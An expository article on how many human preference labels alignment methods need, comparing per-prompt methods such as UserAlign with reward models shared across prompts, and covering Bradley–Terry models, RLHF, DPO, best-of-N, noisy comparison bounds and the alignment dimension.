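# Per-prompt and cross-prompt sample efficiency in preference-based alignment of language models

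## What does it mean to learn preferences prompt by prompt or across prompts?

Preference-based alignment methods fit a language model's behaviour to what people want, using people's choices between pairs of answers. A user types a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or the latest turn of a conversation. The model assigns a probability to every possible reply and draws one at random, so the same prompt can yield many different answers. A person reads two of them and picks the better one. That judgement, together with its prompt, is a preference label. Developers use these comparisons because, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, and nobody has a formula for helpfulness or tact.

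Preference labels take time and money to collect, and users keep writing new prompts, so it matters whether a label from one prompt helps with others. Some methods learn prompt by prompt, treating each prompt as a separate problem and asking people about that prompt alone. Others learn across prompts, which means they assume that prompts have something in common and use labels from earlier prompts when answering new ones. How many labels this saves depends on what the prompts share.

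Recent preference datasets vary widely in size. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas et al., 2026) describes a French government website where visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote. The site gathered more than 250,000 votes and 600,000 prompts between October 2024 and 7 February 2026. Visitors write nearly all the prompts themselves, so few prompts can have more than one vote. Labels for long tasks are scarcer. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites, each from a user who had spent at least a minute trying them out, for a total of at least 114 hours. Much larger collections rely mostly on machine judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) assembled 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million. Human annotators took part only in a first stage of about one million pairs. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a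 data vendor at around $500,000.

### The Bradley–Terry model and reward models

People disagree, and the same person may choose differently on another day, so a label is only evidence about which answer is better. The usual way to handle this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), the answer's reward, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

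The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the chance that a person picks A is about 73%. A difference of 3 raises it to 95%, and equal rewards give even odds. Adding 10 to both rewards does not change the probability, so comparisons between answers to one prompt cannot determine the absolute level of that prompt's rewards.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the 27% who pick B do so because their tastes differ from the majority's, not because they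 made a mistake. The formula also follows if people share the same values but their judgement varies from one occasion to the next.

A reward model is a function, learned from labels, that estimates r. Usually it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and answer. In the training procedure that Lambert describes, each label contributes a loss of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), and the developer adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. With the scores above, a label in favour of A adds a loss of 0.31 and a label in favour of B adds 1.31, so training moves the scores towards the order that matches more of the labels.

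Alignment data has too few comparisons per answer to estimate a separate score for each one, as Sun and colleagues show by comparing two uses of the same formula. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes, had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or more than 26,000 contests per model. In alignment data, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers come with N/2 labels, but estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N labels. A table of separate scores would also have no entry for an answer that nobody had judged. A reward model avoids both problems by computing scores from features of the text that recur across prompts. Most alignment work therefore shares labels across prompts by default.

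### From labels to answers

Developers commonly use labels in one of three ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they first fit a reward model r̂ to labels from many prompts. Then they let the language model produce answers, score them with r̂, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, write the objective as the average, over prompts and answers, of

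r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is the model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much their answers differ, and the positive number β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because r̂ is an estimate, and a model trained only to maximize it will eventually exploit its errors.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. For a given reward r, the optimal policy for the objective above has π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to x. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. The developer can therefore use the scaled log-ratio in place of the reward and train the language model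 on the labels in a single stage.

Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged. For each new prompt, it draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. With N = 16, generating each reply takes sixteen times as much compute but requires no new labels.

RLHF and DPO use the labels from all prompts to train one set of weights, and best-of-N also shares labels across prompts because its reward model is trained on all of them. Learning prompt by prompt has to be a deliberate choice. A per-prompt method shows a person candidate answers to one prompt, asks for comparisons until a winner is clear, and carries nothing over to the next prompt.

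### Labels, generated answers and computation

Sample efficiency here means the number of preference labels a method needs to reach a stated quality. That quality is specified by a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With n labels, the method must choose an answer whose reward is within ε of the best available, with probability at least 1 − δ. Two methods can be compared only at the same ε and δ.

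The word "sample" causes trouble, because much of the literature also uses it for an answer drawn from a model. Drawing answers costs computation, as do scoring them and training on them, but none of this requires a person. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, keep two separate counts, one for requests for feedback and one for draws from the model, and they show that the two can come apart. The dividing factor is coverage: how likely the starting model is to produce the good answers that a method hopes to select. For a simple class of models with d adjustable numbers, some algorithms need an amount of feedback that grows with d and does not depend on coverage at all. The number of draws does depend on it. Up to a ceiling set by β, no algorithm in their framework can get by with many fewer draws than it takes for a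 good answer to turn up by chance. (Their feedback consists of numerical scores, though their main algorithms extend to preference labels.)

Hanneke and colleagues count the answers drawn separately from the labels needed to learn which one to pick. Suppose at least one answer in ten is acceptable at every prompt. Then (1/0.1) · log(1/0.01), or about 46 draws, are enough for at least one acceptable answer to appear with 99% probability. Learning which of the 46 to pick requires labels, which are not included in that number. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, count only draws, because they take a reward model as given. A finding that best-of-N needs fewer samples may therefore not mean that it needs fewer human labels.

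### The method and its guarantee

Methods differ in two ways that are easily confused. The first is whether a method uses labels from other prompts to choose an answer to a given prompt. The second is whether its designers have proved or measured a result for each fixed prompt or an average over many prompts. Neither property determines the other, and all four combinations occur.

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, present UserAlign, which starts each prompt with no labels and asks one user to compare answers from a fixed pool. Its theoretical version stops with an answer that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is within ε of the best in the pool. Both the method and this guarantee are per-prompt. The test sets hold between 10 and 100 questions, and a mean score over one of these sets would still be an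 average of separate per-prompt results, because UserAlign shares no information between prompts.

Guarantees for shared methods also differ in whether they hold at every prompt or only over a distribution of prompts. Huang and colleagues prove a bound for best-of-N that holds at any single prompt, even if all the reward model's training labels came from other prompts. The permitted shortfall grows with the reward model's error on answers to that prompt, so where the error is large, the bound still holds but is uninformative. Foster and colleagues bound the shortfall averaged over a distribution of prompts. Hanneke and colleagues require an acceptable answer with probability 1 − ε when the prompt itself is random. Both of these guarantees allow a method to always fail on some prompts.

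| | Result for each prompt | Result on average over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels from this prompt only** | UserAlign: near-best answer in the pool for the prompt at hand (Pădurean and colleagues) | UserAlign's mean score over a set of test questions |
| **Labels shared across prompts** | Best-of-N with one reward model: shortfall bounded by the model's error at that prompt (Huang and colleagues) | Small mean shortfall over a distribution of prompts (Foster and colleagues) |

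A guarantee that holds for every prompt also implies one for the average across prompts. If the shortfall at every prompt is at most ε with probability 1 − δ and never exceeds R, then the expected mean shortfall is at most ε + δR. An average guarantee does not imply a comparable guarantee for each prompt. For example, a mean shortfall of 0.02 over 1,000 prompts could come from a shortfall of 0.02 on every prompt, or from no shortfall on 980 prompts and a shortfall of 1 on the other 20.

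Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, construct a case where sharing produces this pattern. There are N prompts with two answers each, and two numbers describe how the answers differ. The difference between the better and the worse answer is (1, 0) for N − 1 prompts and (−1/2, √3/2) for the last. The true reward weights these numbers by α/2 and α√3/2, which puts the better answer ahead by α/2 on every prompt. A developer who labels a few prompts at random will almost certainly miss the last one. Every label then concerns only the first number, so the fitted reward puts all its weight there. It ranks the answers correctly on N − 1 prompts and wrongly on the last.

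With N = 1,000, ten labels and the value of α that Das and colleagues choose, this happens with probability at least 98%. The mean shortfall is about 0.007, but the shortfall on the one odd prompt is 6.9, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that 999 people in 1,000 would have preferred the other answer. The example is artificial, and Das and colleagues note that with more labels than prompts one could label every prompt. In practice prompts outnumber labels, so they judge a method by its largest shortfall over all prompts. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) uses the same measure for rewards that need not be linear in the features.

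### What prompts can have in common

The most common assumption is that one reward function covers all prompts. In its simplest form, a feature map turns each prompt and answer into a vector φ(x, y) of d numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ · φ(x, y). The weights θ are shared across prompts, so every label is evidence about them. Das and colleagues suggest taking φ from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. Scoring 20 answers to each of 10,000 prompts separately means estimating 190,000 differences, while a shared reward function with 64 features means estimating only 64 weights. This assumes that the 64 features are good enough, and the odd prompt above shows what can happen even when they are.

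A weaker assumption is that rewards vary between people, tasks or styles, but only along a few common directions. Low-rank reward models are based on this idea. One reader may care mostly about brevity and another about warmth, yet both rewards could be combinations of the same few components. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) applies a related idea to groups of people. It learns one representation for all the groups, then trains the language model for the group with the lowest average reward. Preferences can also be shared across prompts through written rules. A rule such as "admit it when you do not know" applies to prompts that its author never saw, and people or machines can judge answers against it.

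Whether a method learns prompt by prompt or across prompts is separate from which answers an annotator compares. An annotator may compare answers to different prompts, and Sun and colleagues argue for collecting such comparisons. But ordinary preference labels for two answers to the same prompt also support learning across prompts.

The simplest case is one person asking several questions in a row. UserAlign models each user with a single preference vector θ that applies to every prompt, so the comparisons someone makes between answers about cooking are also evidence about which answers they would prefer about travel. The algorithm nevertheless discards these comparisons and starts the next question from an empty set. Keeping them would require no extra labels, and would help to the extent that the feature map represents a preference for plain, practical advice, for example, in the same coordinates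 for both subjects.

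## How many labels does one prompt need on its own?

Suppose a model has written K answers to one prompt, and every comparison correctly shows which of two answers is better. Finding the best answer then takes K − 1 comparisons, or 19 when K = 20. The developer compares the first two answers, then compares the winner with the next answer, and so on through the list. No method can use fewer, because every answer except the best has to lose at least once to be ruled out, and each comparison has only one loser.

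Sorting all the answers from best to worst takes more comparisons than finding the best one. There are K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, and a comparison with two outcomes can at best halve the number of orders that remain possible. Any sorting method therefore needs at least log₂(K!) comparisons in the worst case, a number that grows roughly like K log₂ K. For 20 answers the minimum is 62. A developer who only wants one answer to show the user can skip the sorting.

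### Noisy labels

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A few labels could easily favor B. If people were evenly split, the share of n labels favoring A would have a standard error of 0.5/√n. With 100 labels, that is 5 percentage points, so a 60% share is two standard errors from a tie. An even split would produce a lead at least that large, for either answer, only about one time in twenty.

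If the true share of labels favoring one response exceeds one half by g, separating it from a tie by two standard errors takes about 1/g² labels. A 75% preference needs about 16 labels, a 55% preference 400, and a 51% preference 10,000.

Fixing the number of labels in advance wastes some of them, because early votes are sometimes lopsided enough to show which answer is better. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple stopping rule when the noise level is known. If each label favours the worse answer with probability 0.4, every vote multiplies the odds that the answer it favours is better by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, a lead of eight votes pushes the odds past 19 to 1, which corresponds to 95% confidence, so labelling can stop there. This takes at most 40 labels on average.

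With more than two answers, the task becomes what statisticians call best-arm identification: choosing comparisons one at a time until the best of K options is clear. Zhu and colleagues work out its cost when every comparison gives the wrong result with the same probability p. For a small failure probability δ, the expected number of labels is about

K · log(1/δ) / D, where D = (1 − 2p) · log((1 − p)/p),

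and no method can do appreciably better in the worst case. At p = 0.4, K = 20 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 740 labels, compared with 19 when comparisons are free of error. The formula becomes exact only as δ approaches zero, so 740 is a rough figure. A second result in the same work replaces log(1/δ) with log(1/(4δ)) and gives a firm minimum at any δ, which here is about 400.

Sorting also takes more comparisons when labels are noisy. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, find the exact factor by which noise multiplies the K log₂ K comparisons needed without errors when K is large. At p = 0.4 the factor is about 43, which suggests about 3,700 labels for 20 answers.

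Real noise differs from pair to pair, since people find it harder to choose between two answers of nearly equal quality. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, allow for this and assume only that one answer beats each of the others more than half the time. An earlier method for this problem needs labels on the order of

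log(1/δ) · Σ 1/Δᵢ²,

where Δᵢ is the amount by which the best answer's share against rival i exceeds one half. Each rival adds its own term to the sum: 100 for a rival that loses 60 to 40, and 10,000 for one that loses 51 to 49.

Saad and colleagues show how to avoid some of the large terms. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, but 90% prefer C to B. Even if A is the best answer overall, ruling out B takes far fewer labels when it is compared with C than with A, once the algorithm has found that C is a strong opponent. This pattern cannot occur under the Bradley–Terry model, where the answer with the highest reward is also the strongest opponent of every other answer. When this is true, a known lower bound matches the sum above, so near-ties still need many labels unless the developer will accept either answer, which the tolerance ε allows.

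### The total for many separate prompts

If the rewards at one prompt can take any values regardless of the rewards at another, labels from the first provide no information about the second. Each prompt then needs its own minimum number of labels, and M prompts need M times as many labels as one. At 740 labels each, 1,000 prompts need 740,000 labels. The 250,000 votes on the French website compar:IA would be enough for about 340 prompts.

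These totals allow a 5% chance of failure at each prompt, so about 50 of the 1,000 prompts could get the wrong answer. A developer who wants 95% confidence that all 1,000 are right has to reduce δ at each prompt to about 0.05/1,000. That raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 9.9 and the total to roughly 2.4 million labels.

The published count for complete rankings has the same form. In *Unified Preference Optimization*, Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) conclude that learning an exact ranking of every answer to every prompt takes on the order of |S| · |A| · log |A| preference labels, where |S| is the number of prompts and |A| the number of possible answers. They prove this by treating a single prompt as a sorting problem with error-free comparisons, then multiplying the result by the number of prompts. For 1,000 prompts with 20 answers each, this comes to about 86,000 labels, while finding only the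 best answer to each prompt would take 19,000.

The multiplication step is valid only if the rankings at different prompts have nothing in common, so the count does not apply when all prompts share one reward function. Badrinath and colleagues also let A contain every text the model could write up to its maximum length, which makes |A| enormous. Their result rules out learning such a table by brute force, but it does not show how many labels alignment needs when a developer chooses from a short list of answers.

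### UserAlign step by step

UserAlign, the per-prompt method of Pădurean and colleagues, usually uses about 20 comparisons or fewer to choose among 20 text answers. One reason is that it is meant to find the answer one particular user likes best, and a single person's choices may be much more consistent than a crowd's. In the example above, 60% of a population preferred A, and much of the noise came from differences in taste.

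The method begins with a pool of answers. For text questions, GPT-4o writes 20. It writes ten from the question alone. For the other ten, it first lists interests that a person asking the question might have and then writes one answer for each, which makes the pool more varied.

The user's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, θ · φ(x, y), with hidden weights θ. A pretrained embedding model supplies the features, 64 of them in most of the text tests. The user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pădurean and colleagues assume that θ has length at most S and that the feature vectors of two answers are at most 1 apart, so the two rewards differ by at most S. They set S = 3, which means that in any comparison the user picks the better answer at most 95% of the time.

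After t comparisons, the algorithm finds the weights θ̂ with the lowest total logistic loss on the user's choices. It also keeps a confidence set of all vectors of length at most S whose loss exceeds that of θ̂ by at most β. The margin β is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ stays in the set throughout.

The algorithm then chooses the next pair. The first answer is the one with the highest reward under θ̂. The second is the answer whose reward could exceed the first's by the most under any vector in the confidence set. This largest possible lead is called B. A large B means that the user's choices so far are consistent with tastes that would make the first answer a poor pick, and the comparison tests that possibility.

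If B is at most ε, the algorithm stops and returns the first answer. Otherwise, the user compares the two answers, and the algorithm adds the result to the data and repeats the cycle. The guarantee follows from the stopping rule because, as long as the true θ is in the set, the best answer in the pool cannot be better than the returned one by more than B.

### How loose the worst case is

Pădurean and colleagues also bound the number of comparisons before the algorithm stops, written τ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

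τ ≤ 24 · Ω · K² · log(8SΩK²/d), where Ω = S² · κ · (d + log(1/δ)) / max(ε, Δ)².

K is the number of answers in the pool, d the number of features, S the limit on the length of θ, and ε the tolerance. Δ is the smallest difference in reward between any two answers in the pool. The constant κ accounts for how little information a choice gives when one answer is far better than the other. It equals 1 divided by the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward difference. The slope is never more than 1/4, so κ is at least 4.

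The bound is about 1.3 billion comparisons when K = 20, d = 64, S = 3, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.5, Δ is smaller than ε, and κ has its most favourable value of 4. With two features instead of 64, it is still about 100 million. But 20 answers form only 190 distinct pairs, so a developer could label each pair 100 times with 19,000 labels.

The factor K² arises because the proof bounds how often the algorithm can choose any one pair before that pair is settled, then adds these bounds over all pairs. The proof drops the terms that represent what comparing two answers reveals about the rest of the pool. As a result, the features only increase the bound, through d, even though the reason for using them is that they let one comparison give information about other answers. The theorem shows that the algorithm stops, but it is useless for budgeting labels.

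The algorithm covered by the theorem is also slow in practice. Pădurean and colleagues ran it with simulated users on four sets of questions, using pretrained features and a limit of 199 comparisons. At ε = 0.5 it reached the limit every time because the margin β is so large. With 64 features, β is about 1,060 after 199 comparisons. Rewards differ by at most 3, so each label can add at most 3.05 to the loss, and 199 labels can add at most about 607. No vector can therefore exceed the margin, and the confidence set still contains every vector it started with.

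### Treating choices as free of error

The practical version of UserAlign also treats every choice as certain. If the user prefers y to y′, the algorithm keeps only the vectors θ for which θ · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)) is at least zero. These vectors form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Each new choice removes the vectors on the other side of its boundary, leaving a narrower wedge of possible preferences. If the choices contradict one another and no vectors remain, the algorithm uses the best-fitting θ̂ instead. The lead B is then zero, so the algorithm stops asking questions.

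This rule is faster, but it loses the guarantee. One mistaken choice permanently removes the true θ, and under the Bradley–Terry model mistakes are common when two rewards are close. Pădurean and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short session about a single task. That is plausible for someone choosing a dinner recipe, but it would be a bad assumption for labels pooled from many people.

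In tests of the practical version, GPT-4o-mini simulated users from short descriptions. Its settings made its choices nearly repeatable, which suits a rule that ignores noise. The win rate was the share of cases in which the user preferred the selected answer to a baseline answer that the model had written before any comparisons. For questions about dinner, with 20 answers each, UserAlign reached a win rate of 100% after an average of 11.4 comparisons at ε = 0.5, and 98.7% after 19.1 at ε = 0. A method that compared random pairs and then fitted θ̂ reached 90% after 20 comparisons and 93% after 199.

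The figure of 19.1 is almost exactly K − 1 because the 64 features alone usually do not rule out any ranking of the 20 answers. Some choice of weights can produce each ranking, so proving that one answer is the best takes at least 19 comparisons, as it would without features. At ε = 0.5 the algorithm can stop sooner because it no longer has to separate answers of nearly equal reward.

### The study with human users

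Pădurean and colleagues then recruited 960 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant received one question, either about food with 20 text answers or about video game artwork with 40 images. Half of them played a character described on the screen, and half followed their own tastes. Either UserAlign or random selection chose the pairs, making eight groups of 120 people. At the end, participants compared the selected answers with the baseline, without knowing which method had produced them.

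| Task | Comparisons | Random pairs: win rate | UserAlign: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, playing a character | 5 | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Text, playing a character | 10 | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Text, own tastes | 5 | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Text, own tastes | 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, playing a character | 10 | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Images, playing a character | 20 | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Images, own tastes | 10 | 78.3% | 79.8% |
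| Images, own tastes | 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% |

UserAlign led in all eight rows, but by varying margins. Each win rate has a standard error of roughly three to four points. Among people who followed their own tastes, UserAlign led by 9.1 points for text after ten comparisons, a little under two standard errors of the difference. Its lead for images was 3.2 points after 20 comparisons, which could easily be due to chance. The advantage was clearer when participants played a character, perhaps because a written description makes choices more consistent.

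Most of the improvement came from asking the user for any comparisons at all. An answer picked at random from the pool won only 42% to 47% of the time. Five random comparisons on a text question raised the win rate by nearly 30 points, and choosing the pairs carefully added another 6 to 11 points. A high win rate means only that the method found an answer better than the baseline, which may not be the user's favourite.

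Ten comparisons may be acceptable for one question, but a person who asked 20 questions would have to make 200 at the same rate. Each session in the study dealt with a single question and lasted about seven and a half minutes on average, including the final evaluation.

### Sharing within a prompt and beyond it

UserAlign uses no labels from other prompts, but it shares information between answers to the same prompt. Five random pairs include at most ten of the 20 text answers, yet the fitted weights assign a reward to all 20. If the user prefers a vegetable curry to a steak, other answers with features similar to the curry's also rank higher.

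The benefit is easiest to see in a large pool. In another test with simulated users, Pădurean and colleagues increased the pool to 1,000 answers. Finding the best one without features would take 999 comparisons even if every choice were correct. After 20 comparisons, which can cover at most 40 answers, UserAlign's selection beat the baseline 97% of the time, compared with 83% for random pairs.

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) gives a theoretical account of the same effect. It represents items as points in d-dimensional space and assumes that their ranking follows from distances in that space. An algorithm that chooses each comparison based on earlier results can then recover a typical ranking of K items from on the order of d log K error-free comparisons, rather than K log K. An algorithm that chooses pairs at random needs almost all of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Random selection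 did much less harm in the UserAlign study, where the goal was to find a good answer rather than the full ranking. Adaptive selection also loses its advantage when d is large compared with K, as it was with 64 features and 20 answers.

UserAlign estimates the weights θ from scratch for each question, even though they describe the user rather than the question. Pădurean and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that reusing choices from earlier questions could reduce the number of comparisons.

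In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), a simulated student asks 24 questions in a row and makes one comparison on each, while a single preference vector stays fixed for the whole session. The total is only slightly more than UserAlign uses on one text question at ε = 0. The vector is easier to carry over from one question to the next because its features mean the same thing whatever the subject. Six features identify an answer's teaching style, such as worked examples or rigorous proofs, rather than its wording, and a seventh rates how well that style suits the question.

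## What can be promised for a prompt that nobody has labelled?

Suppose every prompt has two possible answers, and a separate fair coin toss decides which one people prefer for each prompt. A developer collects labels on a million prompts and then receives a new prompt. These labels depend only on the earlier tosses, so the developer's chance of picking the preferred answer is still one half. A better algorithm would not help, because the same labels were equally likely whichever answer people prefer for the new prompt.

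If a fair coin flip decides which response is correct for each prompt, labels help only when the same prompt comes back. If they cover a quarter of the prompts that users send, the developer gets that quarter right and half of the rest wrong, for an error rate of 37.5%. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a general version. For any learning method and a large enough set of possible inputs, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly but on which the method has, with probability at least 10%, an error rate of at least 10%. The proof averages over all ways of assigning the correct answers, as the coin flips do here.

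*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning is possible only if one excludes cases where labels follow no system. Human preferences clearly follow some system, so the important question is how much of it a developer has to assume.

### The alignment dimension

Hanneke and colleagues answer this question for rewards that score every answer as either good (1) or bad (0). The true reward function is unknown, but it belongs to a known collection R, called the reward class. Any assumption about what prompts have in common is an assumption about R. They assume that for every prompt, the model writes a good answer with probability at least γ.

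The developer draws m prompts at random, has the model write k answers to each, and gets a verdict on every answer. The method is then given a new prompt from the same source, again with k answers, and must pick a good one with probability at least 1 − ε. It is allowed to miss this target with probability at most δ, since the labelled prompts may be unrepresentative. The class is learnable if, for any γ, ε and δ, finite values of k and m are enough whatever the true reward function in R and the source of prompts.

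Whether a class is learnable depends on how many independent preferences it allows. Take a list of d pairs of answers, each attached to a prompt, and pick a winner in every pair. There are 2^d ways to do this. Suppose that for each of them, R contains a function that rates all the winners good and all the losers bad. Then the preferences in these pairs can be as unrelated as coin tosses, and labels on some pairs need not reveal anything about the others. The alignment dimension of R is the largest d for which such a list exists. In symbols, the list consists of triples (xᵢ, yᵢ⁰, yᵢ¹), and for every string b of d zeros and ones there must be some r in R with

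r(xᵢ, yᵢ^bᵢ) = 1 and r(xᵢ, yᵢ^(1−bᵢ)) = 0 for every i from 1 to d.

Several pairs may belong to the same prompt, so the dimension counts independent preferences rather than prompts. If there are lists of every length, the dimension is infinite, as it is when a separate coin flip decides the preference for each of infinitely many prompts.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a reward class is learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. One half of the proof, a careful version of the coin argument, shows that if the dimension is at least 4mk², then for any method there is a reward function in the class and a source of prompts for which, with probability at least 2/7, the method picks a bad answer at least one time in eight.

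Any finite class of candidate reward functions is learnable by this test. A list of d independent pairs requires 2^d different functions, so a class of a million functions has dimension at most 19, however many prompts there are.

### Choosing an answer by tournament

The other half of the proof is a method that works whenever the dimension is finite. It learns to compare answers rather than to identify good ones. From each labelled prompt, it takes two of the k answers at random and keeps the pair if exactly one is good. These pairs train a comparator, a function that predicts which of two answers is better. At a new prompt, the method applies the comparator to every pair among the k candidates and returns the candidate with the most wins.

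If the comparator is right about every pair with one good and one bad answer, the answer with the most wins must be good, no matter how the comparator judges two good answers or two bad ones. Suppose three of ten answers are good. Each good answer beats all seven bad ones, so it has at least seven wins. A bad answer loses to all three good ones and can beat at most the six other bad ones.

For an alignment dimension d of at least 1, Hanneke and colleagues show that it is enough to have

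k ≥ (1/γ) · log(2/ε) and m ≥ C · (k²/ε) · (d · log²(dk/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where C is a constant that they do not specify. The total number of possible prompts does not appear. Labels on a finite sample can therefore support a promise about an unlimited supply of new prompts, as long as the promise is about the average over that supply.

The formula is too loose for planning how many prompts to label. If one answer in ten is good and the target is 99% success, the tournament needs 53 candidates, which form 1,378 pairs. To keep the total risk low enough, the proof requires the comparator to misjudge fewer than four random pairs in a million. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 330 million labelled prompts before multiplying by C. For the same numbers, the coin argument gives a lower bound of less than one prompt. So the theorem establishes which classes can be learned but barely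 narrows down how many labels are needed.

### When no labels are needed

Learning to choose a good answer can be much easier than learning the reward function. In one of Hanneke and colleagues' examples, there are infinitely many prompts, each with two possible answers, which we can call cautious and bold. The cautious answer is good for every prompt, while the bold answer is good for some and bad for others, in any pattern.

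Nobody can learn this reward function from a finite number of labels, because whether the bold answer is good at one prompt is unrelated to whether it is good at any other. But the developer can choose well without labels by drawing several answers and returning the cautious one if it appears, and the bold one otherwise. If the model writes each answer half the time, seven draws include the cautious answer more than 99% of the time. The alignment dimension is zero, since no function in the class rates the bold answer good and the cautious one bad.

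The standard method of fitting a reward function and then maximizing it can fail on an unlabelled prompt. Suppose the bold answer is bad on every prompt and has been labelled bad on a thousand of them. A reward function that rates it bad on those thousand prompts and good on all others fits the data perfectly. On a new prompt, this function rates both answers good, so the choice depends on how the developer breaks the tie.

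In another example, every prompt has its own hidden length limit, and an answer is good if it stays within that limit. The shortest candidate is then good whenever any candidate is, so choosing a good answer again requires no labels. Choosing a reward function from this class, however, means guessing the limit at each new prompt. If one candidate is just within the true limit and another just beyond it, only an exactly correct guess separates them. A score that fell steadily with length would solve the problem. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether real-valued scores could make the standard recipe work in general.

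In both examples it is safe to return an answer that is acceptable under every remaining reward function. This cautious rule fails if the cautious and bold answers swap roles at a single unknown prompt. Any new prompt might be the exception, so neither answer is acceptable under all the remaining reward functions. The alignment dimension is now 1, but the class is still learnable, because the exceptional prompt will probably appear among the labelled ones if it is common. If it is rare, getting it wrong has little effect on the success rate, although a user who sends that prompt still gets a bad answer.

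### What the labels have to show

The theorem assumes error-free verdicts of good or bad on every answer, which is more than a preference label provides. Hanneke and colleagues leave open the case closest to practice, with real-valued rewards, two answers per prompt and one label showing which of them is better. Part of the difficulty is stating how good the model must be to begin with when no line separates good answers from bad ones. (Bounds on the number of preference labels do exist if the reward is a weighted sum of known features.)

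When rewards are only good or bad, verdicts and comparisons differ less than they seem to. The tournament's training step uses only one pair from each prompt, so a comparison label would be enough if it allowed "no difference" as an answer.

Showing a learner only correct answers can be much less informative than telling it whether a particular answer is correct. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that must produce one correct answer when each input has at most ℓ of them. In one example with three possible answers, either answer 1 is correct for every input, along with answer 2 or 3 depending on the input, or answers 2 and 3 are correct for every input and answer 1 never is. Asking once whether answer 1 is correct shows which case holds, and the learner can then give the same correct answer for every input. But if the learner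 sees only demonstrations of correct answers, and the teacher never uses answer 1, no number of demonstrations will help it tell the two cases apart.

Even when demonstrations are enough in principle, a learner may need far more of them than of examples that show every correct answer. With ℓ = 2, the worst classes need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations but only about 1/ε such examples, a factor of around 100 at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. This gap does not arise when the list of candidate rewards is finite. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives a method for that case whose shortfall after m demonstrations is on the order of log|R|/m, where |R| is the number of candidates, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the demonstrations needed.

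### When the reward model's error is known

Now suppose that someone has already trained a reward model r̂, and that its error at the new prompt x is known. How good an answer can the developer then guarantee? Huang and colleagues measure the error by the average squared difference between r̂ and the true reward r*, over answers that the model being aligned would write:

ε²(x) = average of (r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))², with y drawn from π_ref.

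A small error does not guarantee a good choice, because it can be concentrated in rare answers. Suppose that 1% of the model's answers to a prompt come in an unusual format, and that their true reward is either 1 for all of them or 0 for all of them. All other answers have a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores every answer at 0.5. In both cases ε²(x) is 0.0025. Since r̂ is also the same in both, it doesn't show whether the unusual answers are the best or the worst. Any method that chooses using r̂ therefore falls short of the best choice by at least 0.25 on average in at least one of the two cases.

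Better coverage reduces this risk. If a quarter of the answers had the unusual format, the same ε²(x) would allow an error of only 0.1 on them. Huang and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient C(x), the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from π*, where π_ref is the model and π* is some better way of answering. A high coefficient therefore means poor coverage. If good answers make up a share γ of the model's output, and π* gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions as the model, then C(x) = 1/γ. In the original example with the unusual format, C(x) is 100.

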